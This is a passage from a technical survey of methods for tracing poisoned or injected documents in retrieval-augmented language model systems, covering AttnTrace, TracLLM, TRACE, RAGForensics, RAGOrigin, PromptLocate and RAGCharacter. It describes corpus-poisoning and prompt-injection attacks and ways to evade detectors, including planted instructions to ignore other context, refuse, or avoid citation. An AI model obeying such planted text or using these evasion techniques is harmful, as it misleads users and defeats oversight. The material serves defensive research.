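*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores documents by the model's attention weights, which RAGE can use to decide which sets to test first. The method gives the model the prompt followed by the reported answer. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the context, it averages the attention that token receives from the answer's tokens across all layers and attention heads.

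A document's score is the average attention on the five tokens that receive the most. Averaging over every token works less well because attention concentrates on a few, often full stops, and the rest is mostly noise.

Interchangeable documents also cause trouble for scoring, because attention weights add up to 1 and documents with the same message have to share them. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the weight that any one of m responsible tokens can receive. The limit is 1/m if the model represents those tokens identically.

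Their remedy is to score a random 40% of the documents at a time. They do this 30 times and average the results:

α(d) = (e₁(d) + … + e₃₀(d)) / 30,

where eⱼ(d) is the document's score in sample j, or 0 if the sample leaves it out. If the full context has five poisoned documents, a sample contains two on average, so each receives more attention.

AttnTrace needs a model whose internals the investigator can access. If the generator is closed, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the same prompt and answer in its place. TracLLM needs only answer probabilities, and if those are unavailable, it can compare the wording of the answers.

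### Accuracy and running time

Both papers use the same test. The retriever returned 50 documents from PoisonedRAG's three datasets, with five poisoned documents planted per question. Each method then flagged five documents as suspects for an answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of flagged documents that were poisoned.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per answer, Natural Questions |
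|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 27 | 34 | 32.5 |
| Document alone | 87 | 77 | 74 | 1.8 |
| Shapley, 10 orders | 82 | 75 | 71 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 samples | 83 | 74 | 74 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89 | 80 | 78 | 144.2 |
| AttnTrace | 96 | 95 | 89 | 8.5 |

Leave-one-out does badly because most of these documents can change the answer on their own, so removing one leaves others that have the same effect. The document-alone score does well because it tests each document by itself, and it takes less than two seconds. An investigator who suspects this type of attack has little reason to start with a slower method.

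That score fails when documents depend on each other. In another test, one poisoned document attributed the true answer to Wikipedia and a false answer to an entertainment magazine, and a second contained an instruction to trust the magazine. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the document-alone score found 36% of the poisoned documents, TracLLM found 91%, and AttnTrace found 99%.

Asking a model which documents it used is also fast, but an attacker can easily sabotage it. GPT-4o's citations were 88% accurate on Natural Questions, but accuracy fell to 50% after the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each poisoned document.

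### Attacks designed to evade the scores

The TracLLM paper tests 13 existing attacks but none designed to evade TracLLM. It argues from its proof that a document can't easily be both effective and hard to trace. That argument depends on the proof's assumptions, which an attack that needs three documents out of four would not satisfy.

The AttnTrace paper tests two evasive attacks. The first adds 20 tokens to a malicious instruction, optimised both to force the target answer and to keep attention on the instruction low. Over 50 questions, it forced the target answer at least 94% of the time, and AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first in every successful case. The second attack optimises the tokens only for low attention. It succeeded 28% of the time with the tokens at the start and 62% with them at the end, and AttnTrace still found the malicious text every time. Each context held only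 one malicious text and ten clean ones, so a coordinated group of malicious texts might be harder to trace.

The second attack split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a long document. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages in three datasets. RAGOrigin, which scores each document separately, found 28% to 37%. The researchers removed the user's own instruction from the prompt for this test, because current models tend to resist the attack when that instruction is present.

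### TRACE: looking for a repeated answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that screens the retrieved documents before the generator answers. TRACE looks for a phrase that strongly influences the model in several documents, since that phrase may be the attacker's target answer.

1. For each document, TRACE measures how sensitive the log-probability of the words "Yes, the answer is:" is to small changes in each token's embedding. This measure is the size of a gradient, so it requires access to the model's parameters.
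2. It takes the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in at least four of the five documents.
3. It repeats the measurement with each phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:". If one of the phrase's own tokens is among the three most influential in at least three documents, it raises an alarm and reports that token as part of the likely target answer.

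With these thresholds and five poisoned documents in the context, TRACE caught 88% of attacks on three small open models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean contexts. It identified at least part of the target answer in 81% of attacks. It took an average of 3.8 seconds per question.

Detection depends on the attacker filling the context with poisoned documents. The detection rate fell to 23% when three of the five documents were poisoned, and to 10%, below the false-alarm rate, when only one was. Lower thresholds raised these rates to 90% and 68%, but they can only add to the false alarms. The method also raises false alarms when clean documents agree with each other. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three supported the correct answer.

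Chen and colleagues do not test an adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that a single poisoned document, or several that paraphrase the target answer, may escape detection. They recommend TRACE only as a first screen. If one question in 1,000 had a poisoned context, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every real one. It also doesn't rank documents, so after an alarm the investigator still has to find the ones responsible.

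### Does deleting the top documents flip the answer?

A high leave-one-out score means that deleting the document makes the reported answer less likely. A high attention or gradient score is less direct evidence of this effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that such scores can't detect when a model settles on an answer and then finds a source to justify it, because the source receives attention anyway. It recommends comparing the probability of the claim with and without the document.

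The TracLLM and AttnTrace papers both check their results by deleting the five top-scoring documents from the prompt and regenerating the answer. These tests used three poisoned documents per question. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared, as a percentage.

| Test | No attack | Attack, nothing deleted | Attack, top five deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM, Natural Questions | 5 | 50 | 7 |
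| TracLLM, HotpotQA | 17 | 68 | 19 |
| TracLLM, MS-MARCO | 9 | 39 | 16 |
| AttnTrace, Natural Questions | 6 | 49 | 4 |
| AttnTrace, Natural Questions, GPT-5 as generator | 4 | 42 | 4 |

In four of the five tests, deletion brought the rate back to about what it was without an attack. The GPT-5 result is especially useful because nobody outside OpenAI can read that model's attention. The scores came from Llama's attention instead, and they still identified documents that mattered to GPT-5.

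The check is less demanding than a search for a minimum removal set. Five documents were deleted and only three were poisoned, so at least two of the deleted documents were clean, and neither paper tests whether a smaller set would have been enough. The documents were deleted from the prompt, so no lower-ranked documents replaced them. Neither paper compares its method with deleting the retriever's five highest-ranked documents, which might work nearly as well, since PoisonedRAG's documents begin with the question.

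For larger attacks, Wang and colleagues delete the five top-scoring passages and ask the question again. If the answer hasn't changed, they run TracLLM again on the remaining text. With ten malicious instructions hidden in a long document, this took 2.11 runs on average and cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. It found 80% of the malicious passages, so the answer can change while some of them remain.

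The other methods have not had this check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete ContextCite's top k sources, but they measure how far the answer's log-probability falls, not whether the answer changes. RAGonite deletes evidence to compute its scores, but its accuracy is measured only by which page the top evidence came from. The TRACE paper includes no removal test.

A document can also contribute to an answer without supporting it. Wang and colleagues took the top-scoring document for each of a set of Natural Questions answers and used a judge model to check whether it supported the answer. By that check, 77% did. In the other cases, the answering model may have misinterpreted the document or combined it with others.

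A high score also doesn't mean that someone planted the document. In 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Wang and colleagues gave TracLLM the 303 comments from the Reddit thread behind that advice, and it correctly identified the joke comment responsible.

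## Tracing poisoned documents across the whole corpus

Contribution scores rank only the documents in the prompt, so they can miss other documents the attacker planted. Suppose an attacker plants 40 documents, each able to produce the false answer alone, and they take the first 40 places in the retrieval ranking. With K = 5, the logged prompt contains only five of them. An operator who deleted only the documents in each prompt would have to do so eight times before a legitimate document was retrieved.

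Two published systems, both built by the same research group, search further down the ranking. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge each document, while RAGOrigin scores the documents and splits them into two groups.

### RAGForensics: judging one document at a time

RAGForensics starts from a misgeneration event.

1. The retriever returns the K highest-ranked documents for the question.
2. For each document, a judge model reads the question, the reported answer and the document, and decides whether the document tries to induce that answer.
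3. The system deletes the documents labelled "yes" and keeps the others.
4. The retriever runs again on the smaller corpus. The search ends when the judge has labelled K documents as benign.

Zhang and colleagues prompt the judge to set aside its own knowledge, ignore whether the document is true, and give a short explanation. They asked for the explanation because they expected step-by-step reasoning to make the labels more reliable. The judge can be a different model from the generator.

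A document that the judge has labelled benign stays in the top K, because the system only removes other documents. The search therefore ends when the judge has labelled every document in the top K benign.

The following constructed run uses K = 5 and five poisoned documents, and the judge makes no mistakes. The retriever ranks the documents p1, p2, b1, p3, p4, b2, p5, b3, b4, b5, where each p is poisoned and each b is benign.

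| Round | Retrieved | Deleted | Benign documents found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1, p2, b1, p3, p4 | p1, p2, p3, p4 | 1 |
| 2 | b1, b2, p5, b3, b4 | p5 | 4 |
| 3 | b1, b2, b3, b4, b5 | none | 5 |

The run finds p5, which was not in the original prompt, without calling the generator. The judge reads ten different documents; in general, it reads K more than it flags. The published algorithm judges the surviving documents again in every round, so this run takes 15 judge calls, but saving the labels would reduce that to ten.

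If the judge wrongly flags a sound document, the corpus loses that document and the search continues. If it misses a poisoned one, that document counts towards the K benign documents needed to end the search. If the first K documents were all poisoned and the judge missed every one, the search would end after one round and would not reach any poisoned documents further down, even obvious ones.

### How well RAGForensics worked

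Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with three attacks. Two were versions of PoisonedRAG. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever; in the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to make the planted documents rank higher. The third attack was instruction injection, in which the planted text contains an instruction to give the false answer. They planted five documents per question, set K to 5 and collected 50 successful attacks for each combination of dataset and attack. GPT-4o-mini was the generator and the judge, and also wrote the PoisonedRAG documents.

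They report three measures:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN),

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP).

TP is the number of poisoned documents the method flagged, and FN is the number it missed. FP is the number of clean documents it flagged, and TN is the number it did not flag.

They adapted several defences and an earlier traceback method for comparison. The table gives the range of results over the nine combinations, in per cent.

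| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 97.4–99.6 | 0.4–2.7 | 0.0–3.2 |
| Asking the generator which documents it used | 83.4–100 | 0.0–2.6 | 0.0–33.3 |
| Clustering, adapted from *Poison Forensics* | 66.6–100 | 0.0–21.7 | 0.0–63.3 |
| Matching keywords in the generator's response to each document | 53.8–84.9 | 0.7–18.1 | 23.9–83.8 |
| Matching keywords in the documents | 40.2–87.5 | 8.9–49.2 | 0.0–71.9 |
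| Flagging unusually unpredictable text (90% threshold) | 16.7–68.2 | 0.0–79.7 | 0.0–100 |

RAGForensics's lead comes from the PoisonedRAG tests. Against instruction injection, asking the generator which documents it used was 100% accurate on Natural Questions and 99.1% on HotpotQA, slightly better than RAGForensics. But an attacker can instruct the generator not to cite a document, as the tests of GPT-4o's citations showed.

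The denominator of the false positive rate is much smaller than the corpus of millions. The published figures fit a count of ten documents per question, five poisoned and five sound. On that count, a rate of 2.7% means the operator would wrongly delete one sound document for about every seven reports.

Accuracy also depends on which documents a method examines. A stricter version of the unpredictability filter flagged nothing in the black-box PoisonedRAG tests, so its accuracy was 44.4% on MS-MARCO, where some of the documents it examined were sound, and 0% on HotpotQA, where all of them were poisoned. The two error rates are therefore a better basis for comparing methods.

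Performance held up when the researchers planted up to 40 documents per question. Accuracy stayed at 95.4% or above when they used GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o as the judge. On MS-MARCO, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, missing 7.6% of the injected instructions while GPT-4o-mini missed none.

Two other tests assumed an attacker who knows how RAGForensics works. In one, each planted document also included a claim that it leads the reader to the correct answer. These documents misled the generator 40% to 92% of the time, but the judge missed at most 2.3% of them. In the other, the attacker put the correct answer somewhere in the planted text. The judge missed at most 4.7% of those documents, and its accuracy never fell below 96.4%. Both attacks still state the false claim openly, though, so the judge only has to detect it.

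RAGForensics also requires the attack to target a specific wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues say it can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because the reported answer then has no clear link to the planted text.

### RAGOrigin: deciding how far down to look

RAGOrigin first chooses a section of the ranking to examine, called the attribution scope. It cuts the ranking into blocks of K documents, starting from the top, and gives the generator one block at a time with the question. A judge model checks whether each new answer agrees with the reported one. If Bⱼ is the jth block and r is the reported answer, the search stops at the first block i for which

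Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ 𝕀[LLM(Bⱼ, q) matches r] = i/2.

The procedure stops when half of the blocks tested so far do not reproduce the answer. If the first two blocks reproduce the answer and the next two do not, it stops after the fourth block and the scope contains 4K documents, or 20 for K = 5. If the first block reproduces it and the second does not, the scope contains 2K documents. For the attack with 40 planted documents, eight blocks would reproduce the answer and eight would not, which gives a scope of 80 documents.

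One sentence in the paper reverses the rule, with the search continuing until at least half of the blocks reproduce the answer. The first block usually reproduces it, which would end the search immediately, so the equation must be the intended version. But if the generator's answers vary and no block reproduces the reported one, the two sides of the equation are never equal, so an implementation needs some other limit on the search.

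### RAGOrigin: three scores and a split

RAGOrigin then gives each document u in the scope three scores.

- Embedding similarity is the retriever's own measure of how close the document is to the question: ES(u) = sim(E(q), E(u)), where E converts text to a vector.
- Semantic correlation measures how easily a language model can predict the question after reading the document: SC(u) = (1/|q|) Σⱼ log P(qⱼ | u, q₁ … qⱼ₋₁), where qⱼ is the jth token of the question and |q| is its length in tokens.
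- Generation influence measures how likely the reported answer is when this is the only document: GC(u) = (1/|r|) Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁), with the same notation for the answer.

The method computes probabilities with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it works even if the vendor doesn't disclose the generator's own probabilities. The generation score is essentially the same as TracLLM's document-alone score.

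The three scores have different scales. RAGOrigin therefore subtracts each score's average over the scope, divides by its standard deviation, and takes the mean of the three results:

RS(u) = [z(ES(u)) + z(SC(u)) + z(GC(u))] / 3,

where z is the rescaled score. Finally, two-means clustering splits the documents into two groups so that each RS value is as close as possible to its own group's average. RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average. Nobody has to set a threshold or guess how many documents the attacker planted.

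In the Sydney example, K is 3 and the ranking is p1, p2, b1, p3, b2, b3. The first block gives "Sydney" and the second gives "Canberra", so the scope contains all six documents, including p3, which was not in the prompt. The retriever ranks the sound document b1 above the poisoned document p3, so embedding similarity alone would order them wrongly. The generation score should correct this, because p3 makes "Sydney" likely and b1 does not.

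Two-means clustering always produces two groups, even when every document is poisoned, so it needs some sound documents for comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of RAGOrigin that examined only the top K documents. It missed 80% of the poisoned documents from one attack, with no false positives and an accuracy of 20%. Those figures would result if all five retrieved documents were poisoned and the clustering separated one from the other four. The same version missed 48% of the poisoned documents from black-box PoisonedRAG. Examining documents beyond the top K therefore reaches lower-ranked poisoned documents and supplies sound ones for comparison.

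The clustering also flags documents when none are poisoned, which is why the researchers propose a separate check for errors that no attack caused.

### Results and cost

The main tests covered five question-answering datasets and nine attacks, with 100 reports for each combination. Each question had five planted documents, and GPT-4o-mini generated the answers. Five attacks are designed to produce a specific false answer: the two versions of PoisonedRAG, prompt injection, HijackRAG and LIAR. The other four, Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison, are designed to produce a refusal.

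RAGOrigin's accuracy was at least 97% in all 45 combinations. Its false positive rate was at most 3%, and its false negative rate rounded to zero every time. After the researchers deleted the flagged documents, at most 1% of the attacks still worked.

The results for an unpredictability filter indicate how many documents were in the scope. The filter flagged nothing in the black-box PoisonedRAG tests, so its accuracy equals the share of sound documents in the scope, which was 57% on Natural Questions and 77% on HotpotQA. With five poisoned documents per question, the average scope must have contained about 12 documents on Natural Questions and 22 on HotpotQA. For a scope of 22, a 2% false positive rate means that about one sound document is wrongly flagged in every three reports.

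Tracing one report took between 1.3 and 2.2 seconds, not much longer than answering the original question, and cost at most $0.0004. The machine had eight data-centre GPUs that ran many of the steps in parallel, so tracing will probably take longer for most operators.

Several other tests on Natural Questions cover problems an investigator would meet. RAGOrigin's accuracy remained at 98% or above when the researchers added ten relevant documents per question after the wrong answer but before the investigation, and when users worded the question differently from the attacker. When the number of planted documents varied from 5 to 50, RAGOrigin missed at most 3% of them. It also worked on a combined corpus of 16.7 million documents.

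Two of the scoring methods for prompts, ContextCite and AttriBoT, did much worse in the same paper, with accuracies of 64% to 76% and 53% to 69% respectively. Zhang and colleagues blame the methods' reliance on a single measure of contribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because each of RAGOrigin's three scores was at least 89% accurate alone. Redundancy may matter more, at least for AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores and so tends to miss interchangeable documents.

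### When the poison's link to the answer is disguised

The RAGOrigin paper also re-tests RAGForensics. RAGForensics still did well against the five attacks meant to produce a specific answer, missing at most 7% of the poisoned documents on any dataset. But it missed 36% to 88% against the four attacks meant to produce a refusal, and those attacks still worked 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers deleted the documents it had flagged.

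In one such case, the question was "How are elephants connected to Gajabrishta?" The planted document repeated the question, then told the generator to ignore all other context and reply that it could not provide false or misleading information. According to the judge's explanation, the reported answer was consistent with the document, but the answer was a standard disclaimer and the document was a restatement of the question. The judge labelled the document benign.

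RAGOrigin flagged the same document because all three of the document's scores were high. The document closely matched the question and made the refusal very likely. RAGOrigin could flag it without anyone having to decide whether a refusal was suspicious.

RAGForensics can also fail when the reported answer is an ordinary false claim. In another test, the attacker added a relevant, legitimate passage to each planted document. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, RAGForensics then missed 37% of the documents planted by the HijackRAG attack and 26% of those planted by LIAR, while RAGOrigin missed none of HijackRAG's and 2% of LIAR's. Adding only the correct answer, as in the earlier paper's test, had a much smaller effect.

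### Attacks designed to evade RAGOrigin

Zhang and colleagues changed all nine attacks in three ways to try to evade RAGOrigin. They added a sound passage, poisoned text aimed at a different question so that each document contributed to several wrong answers, and a string of characters optimised to lower the semantic and generation scores. They did not try to lower embedding similarity, because that would also make the retriever less likely to return the document. On Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO and BoolQ, RAGOrigin's accuracy stayed at 97% or above, and it missed at most 3% of the poisoned documents.

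A separate test used pairs of documents that mislead the generator only when both are in the context. In the paper's example, one document lists Apple's chief executive for two years and gives the current year, and the other contains an instruction to answer only for the later year. The generation score should help little here, because neither document produces the false answer alone, but accuracy was still between 96% and 100%.

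The most likely reason is that the researchers put the target question at the start of every document, as PoisonedRAG does, which raises the two scores based on similarity to the question. The result may not extend to pairs that match the question less closely. If an attacker splits a claim across ordinary-looking passages, those passages could have low generation scores and only average similarity scores. The paper doesn't test that case.

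The researchers also wrote documents designed to have a different effect when the prompt contains the wording of RAGOrigin's scoring prompt. This lowered the generation score, but the similarity scores stayed high and accuracy was at least 99%. In both tests, then, RAGOrigin succeeded mainly because the documents looked unusually relevant, not because it measured their effect on the answer.

An attacker could also misuse RAGOrigin to target sound documents by reporting a correct answer as wrong. RAGOrigin would then look for the documents that support that answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person check the findings before anyone deletes the documents.

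### Independent tests in 2026

Other researchers have since used both methods only as baselines for their own. Chen and colleagues compared RAGForensics with TRACE on PoisonedRAG attacks, using three small models as judges. RAGForensics detected 84.7% to 99.0% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. It did worst on HotpotQA, where it detected 84.7% with Phi-4-mini as the judge and 85.9% with Qwen-3.5-4B. This suggests the choice of judge matters more for small models than the original tests with GPT models implied.

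The comparison counts how many attacks each judge detected, so it doesn't show how many planted documents each one missed. It also gives no false positive rate for RAGForensics, even though a judge that labelled every document "yes" would have scored 100%.

Cui and Liu ran RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, but restricted them to the logged prompt and measured how many of the flagged characters belonged to the planted claim. Both scored very poorly, as one would expect of methods that flag whole documents when the claim is only a phrase. On Natural Questions, their scores never differed by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they probably flagged much the same text. This test could show little of RAGOrigin's main advantages, its wider scope and its handling of refusals.

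No independent group appears to have evaluated either method document by document across a whole corpus. The strongest evidence for both methods comes from their developers.

### Why neither method finds the smallest removal set

RAGForensics uses a judge to decide from the text whether a document supports the reported answer, so it may flag a document that the generator didn't use. It doesn't look for a minimum removal set. RAGOrigin runs the generator, but only to test which blocks are sufficient to produce the answer. Its scores then measure sufficiency and similarity to the question. Both systems test removal only at the end, when the operator deletes all the flagged documents at once.

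In the Sydney example, if the judge makes no mistakes, RAGForensics flags p1 and p2 in the first round and p3 in the second. RAGOrigin should flag the same three documents. A search for the smallest set of removals that changes the answer would stop at two, because deleting any two of the three is enough. The longer list is better for an operator who wants to clean the corpus.

The published measures score that longer list higher. In the earlier case of five planted documents, any three of which can produce the false answer, a perfect search for the smallest removal set misses two of the five, a false negative rate of 40%. If the test also includes five sound documents, its accuracy is 80%. Prompting the generator to name the documents it used did better, with an accuracy of at least 83.4% in the RAGForensics tests.

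The measures can also penalise a correct minimum set. A sound document may mislead the generator only in combination with a planted one. If the minimum set contains only the sound document, the measures count that document as a false positive and the planted one as a false negative.

In the existing benchmarks, the two goals mostly coincide because each of PoisonedRAG's documents usually works on its own. The goals would differ more for attacks that need several documents at once.

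As of December 2026, no published system appears to find a minimum removal set over a whole corpus. RAGE finds one within the prompt, while RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search the corpus for a different kind of set. An operator could combine the two approaches by starting an exact search from the documents that RAGForensics flags. If K is 5 and RAGForensics flags five documents whose deletion changes the answer, the bound on ranking positions leaves at most 125 sets of fewer than five documents to test.

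## Removing a stretch of text or a retrieval step instead of a document

RAGE, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin all keep or delete whole documents. That is too coarse if an attacker has slipped one false sentence into a long and otherwise accurate page, because deleting the page also removes the accurate text. A separate problem arises in systems that search several times before answering, because what they read early affects what they search for next. Deleting an early document from the finished prompt leaves behind later documents that the system might never have looked up without it.

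### One false sentence in a sound document

*Confundo* (2026) describes attackers who insert poisoned text into documents that otherwise look benign. Chunking can split this text, so a single chunk may hold only part of it.

Locating the exact text can also help to show who planted it. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page where a malicious user has posted a comment containing an instruction to the language model. The page's owner may be blameless, and finding the account responsible requires identifying the comment.

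A text of L characters contains L(L + 1)/2 continuous stretches, or 180,300 for a chunk of 600 characters, so testing every one would take far too long. Jia and colleagues instead use a detector, a language model fine-tuned to recognise text that contains an injected instruction, so they don't need replays. Their method has three steps.

1. Cut the document into segments, starting a new one wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words are too dissimilar.
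2. Find the earliest segment at which the detector classes the text so far as contaminated. Mark that segment, take it out, and repeat until the detector passes the rest.
3. Check the text that follows each marked segment. If part of it makes the rest harder for a language model to predict, mark that part too.

The method includes the third step because detectors react to instructions and tend to miss the false material that accompanies them. For the same reason, the method suits injected instructions better than false facts such as "Australia's capital is Sydney", which contain no instruction to detect.

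Jia and colleagues also tried scoring each segment's contribution, using methods including leave-one-out and Shapley scores. These methods located the injected text less accurately, partly because it was hard to choose a threshold separating contaminated segments from clean ones.

### RAGCharacter: masking smaller and smaller pieces

Cui and Liu use replays to look for false claims as well as instructions. Their system, RAGCharacter, masks progressively smaller pieces of the logged prompt and replays the event each time.

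1. Find the highest-ranked document that contains the reported answer, mask just those words and replay. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, mask up to five documents, one at a time. If any documents contain the reported answer, test only those. Keep the document whose masking weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Mask up to five sentences in that document, one at a time, starting with those that contain the answer. If masking a sentence works, go to step 5. If not, keep the best two.
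4. Mask up to 12 phrases, taken from those two sentences where possible, and keep the best one.
5. Halve the result up to six times, keeping a shorter piece that still suppresses the wrong answer. Never go below four characters.
6. Leave the final piece masked and replay. If the problem persists, start again with the new answer, for at most three rounds in all.

If each halving takes two replays, one round needs at most 36 replays and three rounds need at most 108. Cui and Liu say that a single replay in the first step is often enough.

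The limits reduce computation, but they also make the system fail in some cases. Each round masks one stretch of text, so three rounds can't stop an attack in which any one of five documents is enough to produce the false answer. Step 2 skips any document that doesn't contain the reported answer if another one does, even if the skipped document caused the error. It also stops as soon as masking one document works, so if the error depends on a planted document and a sound one together, the system may flag whichever it tests first.

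The piece left after the halving may be much shorter than the planted claim. Masking part of the word "Sydney" might be enough to change the answer, even though the attacker wrote a whole sentence. Cui and Liu therefore record both a causal span, which is the piece found by masking, and an attribution span, which they report as evidence. A fixed rule picks the attribution span. It takes the words of the reported answer where they appear in the document. If they don't appear, it takes the first capitalised phrase of up to six words, or failing that the first word.

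### What the accuracy figures measure

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with five attacks and six generators. Two of the attacks were the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG. The other three, AbvDecoding, CorpusPoison and GASLITE, optimise the wording of planted text so that it ranks highly in searches. If A is the span the system reports and G is the planted span, the scores are

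precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|,

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where |·| counts characters. Averaged over the generators, F1 ranged from 0.860 to 0.978 on Natural Questions and from 0.694 to 0.955 on MS-MARCO. On both datasets, CorpusPoison was the easiest attack to locate and GASLITE the hardest.

These scores don't test the masking, because Cui and Liu calculate them from the attribution span. Another of their measures, intersection over union (IoU), suggests that the task was close to a text search. IoU is the number of characters shared by the reported and planted spans, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. When the spans partly overlap, IoU is always lower than F1. For example, a span that covers half the planted text and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67 but an IoU of 0.50. For AbvDecoding on Natural Questions, however, the average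 F1 is 0.874 and the average IoU is 0.868, so most reported spans must have matched the planted span almost exactly or missed it completely. Since the reported span normally consists of the answer's own words, the planted span must usually contain little else.

The paper leaves out the obvious comparison, a plain search of the prompt for the wrong answer with no replays, so it's unclear how much the replays add to these scores.

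If the planted claim takes up 5% of a document, flagging exactly the right document gives an F1 of about 0.10. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which flag whole documents, scored between 0.03 and 0.14 on Natural Questions.

Cui and Liu also adapted the baselines to return shorter passages, which makes the comparison fairer. For RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, a judge model extracts the part of a suspicious document that supports the wrong answer. A third baseline detects unusually unpredictable text and narrows it down by masking. The table averages F1 over four open-weight generators and gives the range across the five attacks.

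| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0.77–0.95 |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 0.38–0.70 |
| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |
| Unpredictable text, adapted | 0.31–0.51 | 0.25–0.48 |

RAGCharacter still leads clearly, but the scoring may favour it here too. If the benchmark counts only "Sydney" as planted, a judge that quotes "Australia's capital is Sydney" loses points for the extra words. An investigator would probably find the full sentence more useful.

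RAGCharacter also traces an event only if the answer matches text in the prompt, so a text search always has something to find. This rule excludes refusals, although the paper counts unsupported refusals as misgeneration.

It also left very few events for GPT-5-mini, the most cautious generator, which abstained on 88% to 97% of questions. Only 3% to 10% of questions became events. The published rates are consistent with 500 questions per attack, which would mean between 14 and 52 events. One of these small samples largely accounts for the lowest average in the main results, 0.69. With GPT-5-mini on MS-MARCO, RAGCharacter's F1 against GASLITE was 0.321, apparently from about 14 events. Without that result, the average would be 0.77.

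GPT-5-mini was far less cautious in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, probably because the prompt or the choice of questions differed.

The most important figure for a removal test would be how often masking the causal span makes the wrong answer disappear. RAGCharacter records this outcome for every event it traces, but Cui and Liu publish no overall rate. They treat the replay as a secondary check and the overlap scores as the main result.

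They acknowledge that relying on the answer's wording may favour attacks that state the false answer openly. They also assume that one or a few continuous stretches are responsible, whereas real poison may be spread over several documents. On MS-MARCO, accuracy often fell as more documents were retrieved, probably because more of them contained competing claims.

The replays cover only the original prompt, so an operator who removes the false sentence from the corpus still needs to rebuild the index and ask the question again.

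### When the system searches more than once

Many newer systems search repeatedly before they answer. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) sets out this process, known as agentic search. At step t, the language model π reads the question Q and the history hₜ₋₁ of earlier steps, then produces some reasoning rₜ and a new query qₜ:

(rₜ, qₜ) = π(Q, hₜ₋₁).

The retriever returns a set of documents Dₜ, which is added to the history. The model then either searches again or answers. A manipulated Dₜ can therefore change later queries, the number of searches and the final answer.

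*FORGE* (2026) presents an attack that exploits this in agents that write research reports. One early document steers the agent's plan, and later searches bring in more poisoned documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that a single plausible but false document can lead such agents to wrong conclusions on tasks they had previously solved. In some cases, the agent had already retrieved decisive evidence against the false document.

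Suppose a system has to name the capital of the country where a singer was born. She was born in Australia, but a poisoned document says Austria. The first search returns that document, so the system next searches for "capital of Austria", finds an accurate document that says the capital is Vienna, and answers "Vienna".

If the investigator deletes the poisoned document from the finished prompt, the answer will probably still be "Vienna", because the query about Austria and the document about Vienna are still there. Deleting the sound document may well produce "I don't know". Context removal would then identify the sound document, rather than the poisoned one, as the cause of the answer.

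To avoid this, the investigator has to regenerate the run from the first search onward. They keep the log up to that search, delete the poisoned document from the search results, and let the system continue with new queries. The second query should now be about Australia, and the answer should be "Canberra".

A test that keeps the later steps fixed measures only a step's direct effect on the answer. In *LOTAPO*, Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026) replace one search and its results with the placeholder "[DELETE]", keep everything after it, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They use this score in training to reward searches that helped. An investigator could instead score the reported answer to see which steps it drew on directly. In the singer example, the test would point to the second search, although the error began in the first.

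### How many runs an exact search needs

The bound on ranking positions from the earlier corpus search doesn't apply to agentic search, because deleting one document can change the next query, and the new query may retrieve documents from anywhere in the corpus.

A similar argument still limits the search if replays are deterministic and the retriever scores each document independently. A document that a run never retrieves has no effect on that run, so every removal set must contain at least one document from the original run. Delete that document and regenerate. If the reported answer persists, the removal set must also contain at least one document from the new run, and so on. If each run retrieves at most N documents, testing all candidate sets of up to s documents takes at most

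N + N² + … + Nˢ

runs. An agent that reads ten documents in each of four searches has N = 40. Single deletions then take 40 runs, and pairs bring the total to 1,640, each with several calls to the model. A system that searches once and retrieves five documents needs 20 tests for the same sizes.

The queries may vary from run to run even when nobody deletes anything. The investigator then can't assume that an unretrieved document is irrelevant, because the next run might retrieve it.

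### Deleting each document an agent read

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) started from 1,000 HotpotQA questions and ran an agent that could search Wikipedia up to four times, reading up to ten documents per search. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They then deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran everything that followed, which gave 23,322 comparisons.

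One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put the name in its next query and found the answer. A poisoned document could likewise supply a wrong name without mentioning the final answer, so a text search for that answer would miss the document.

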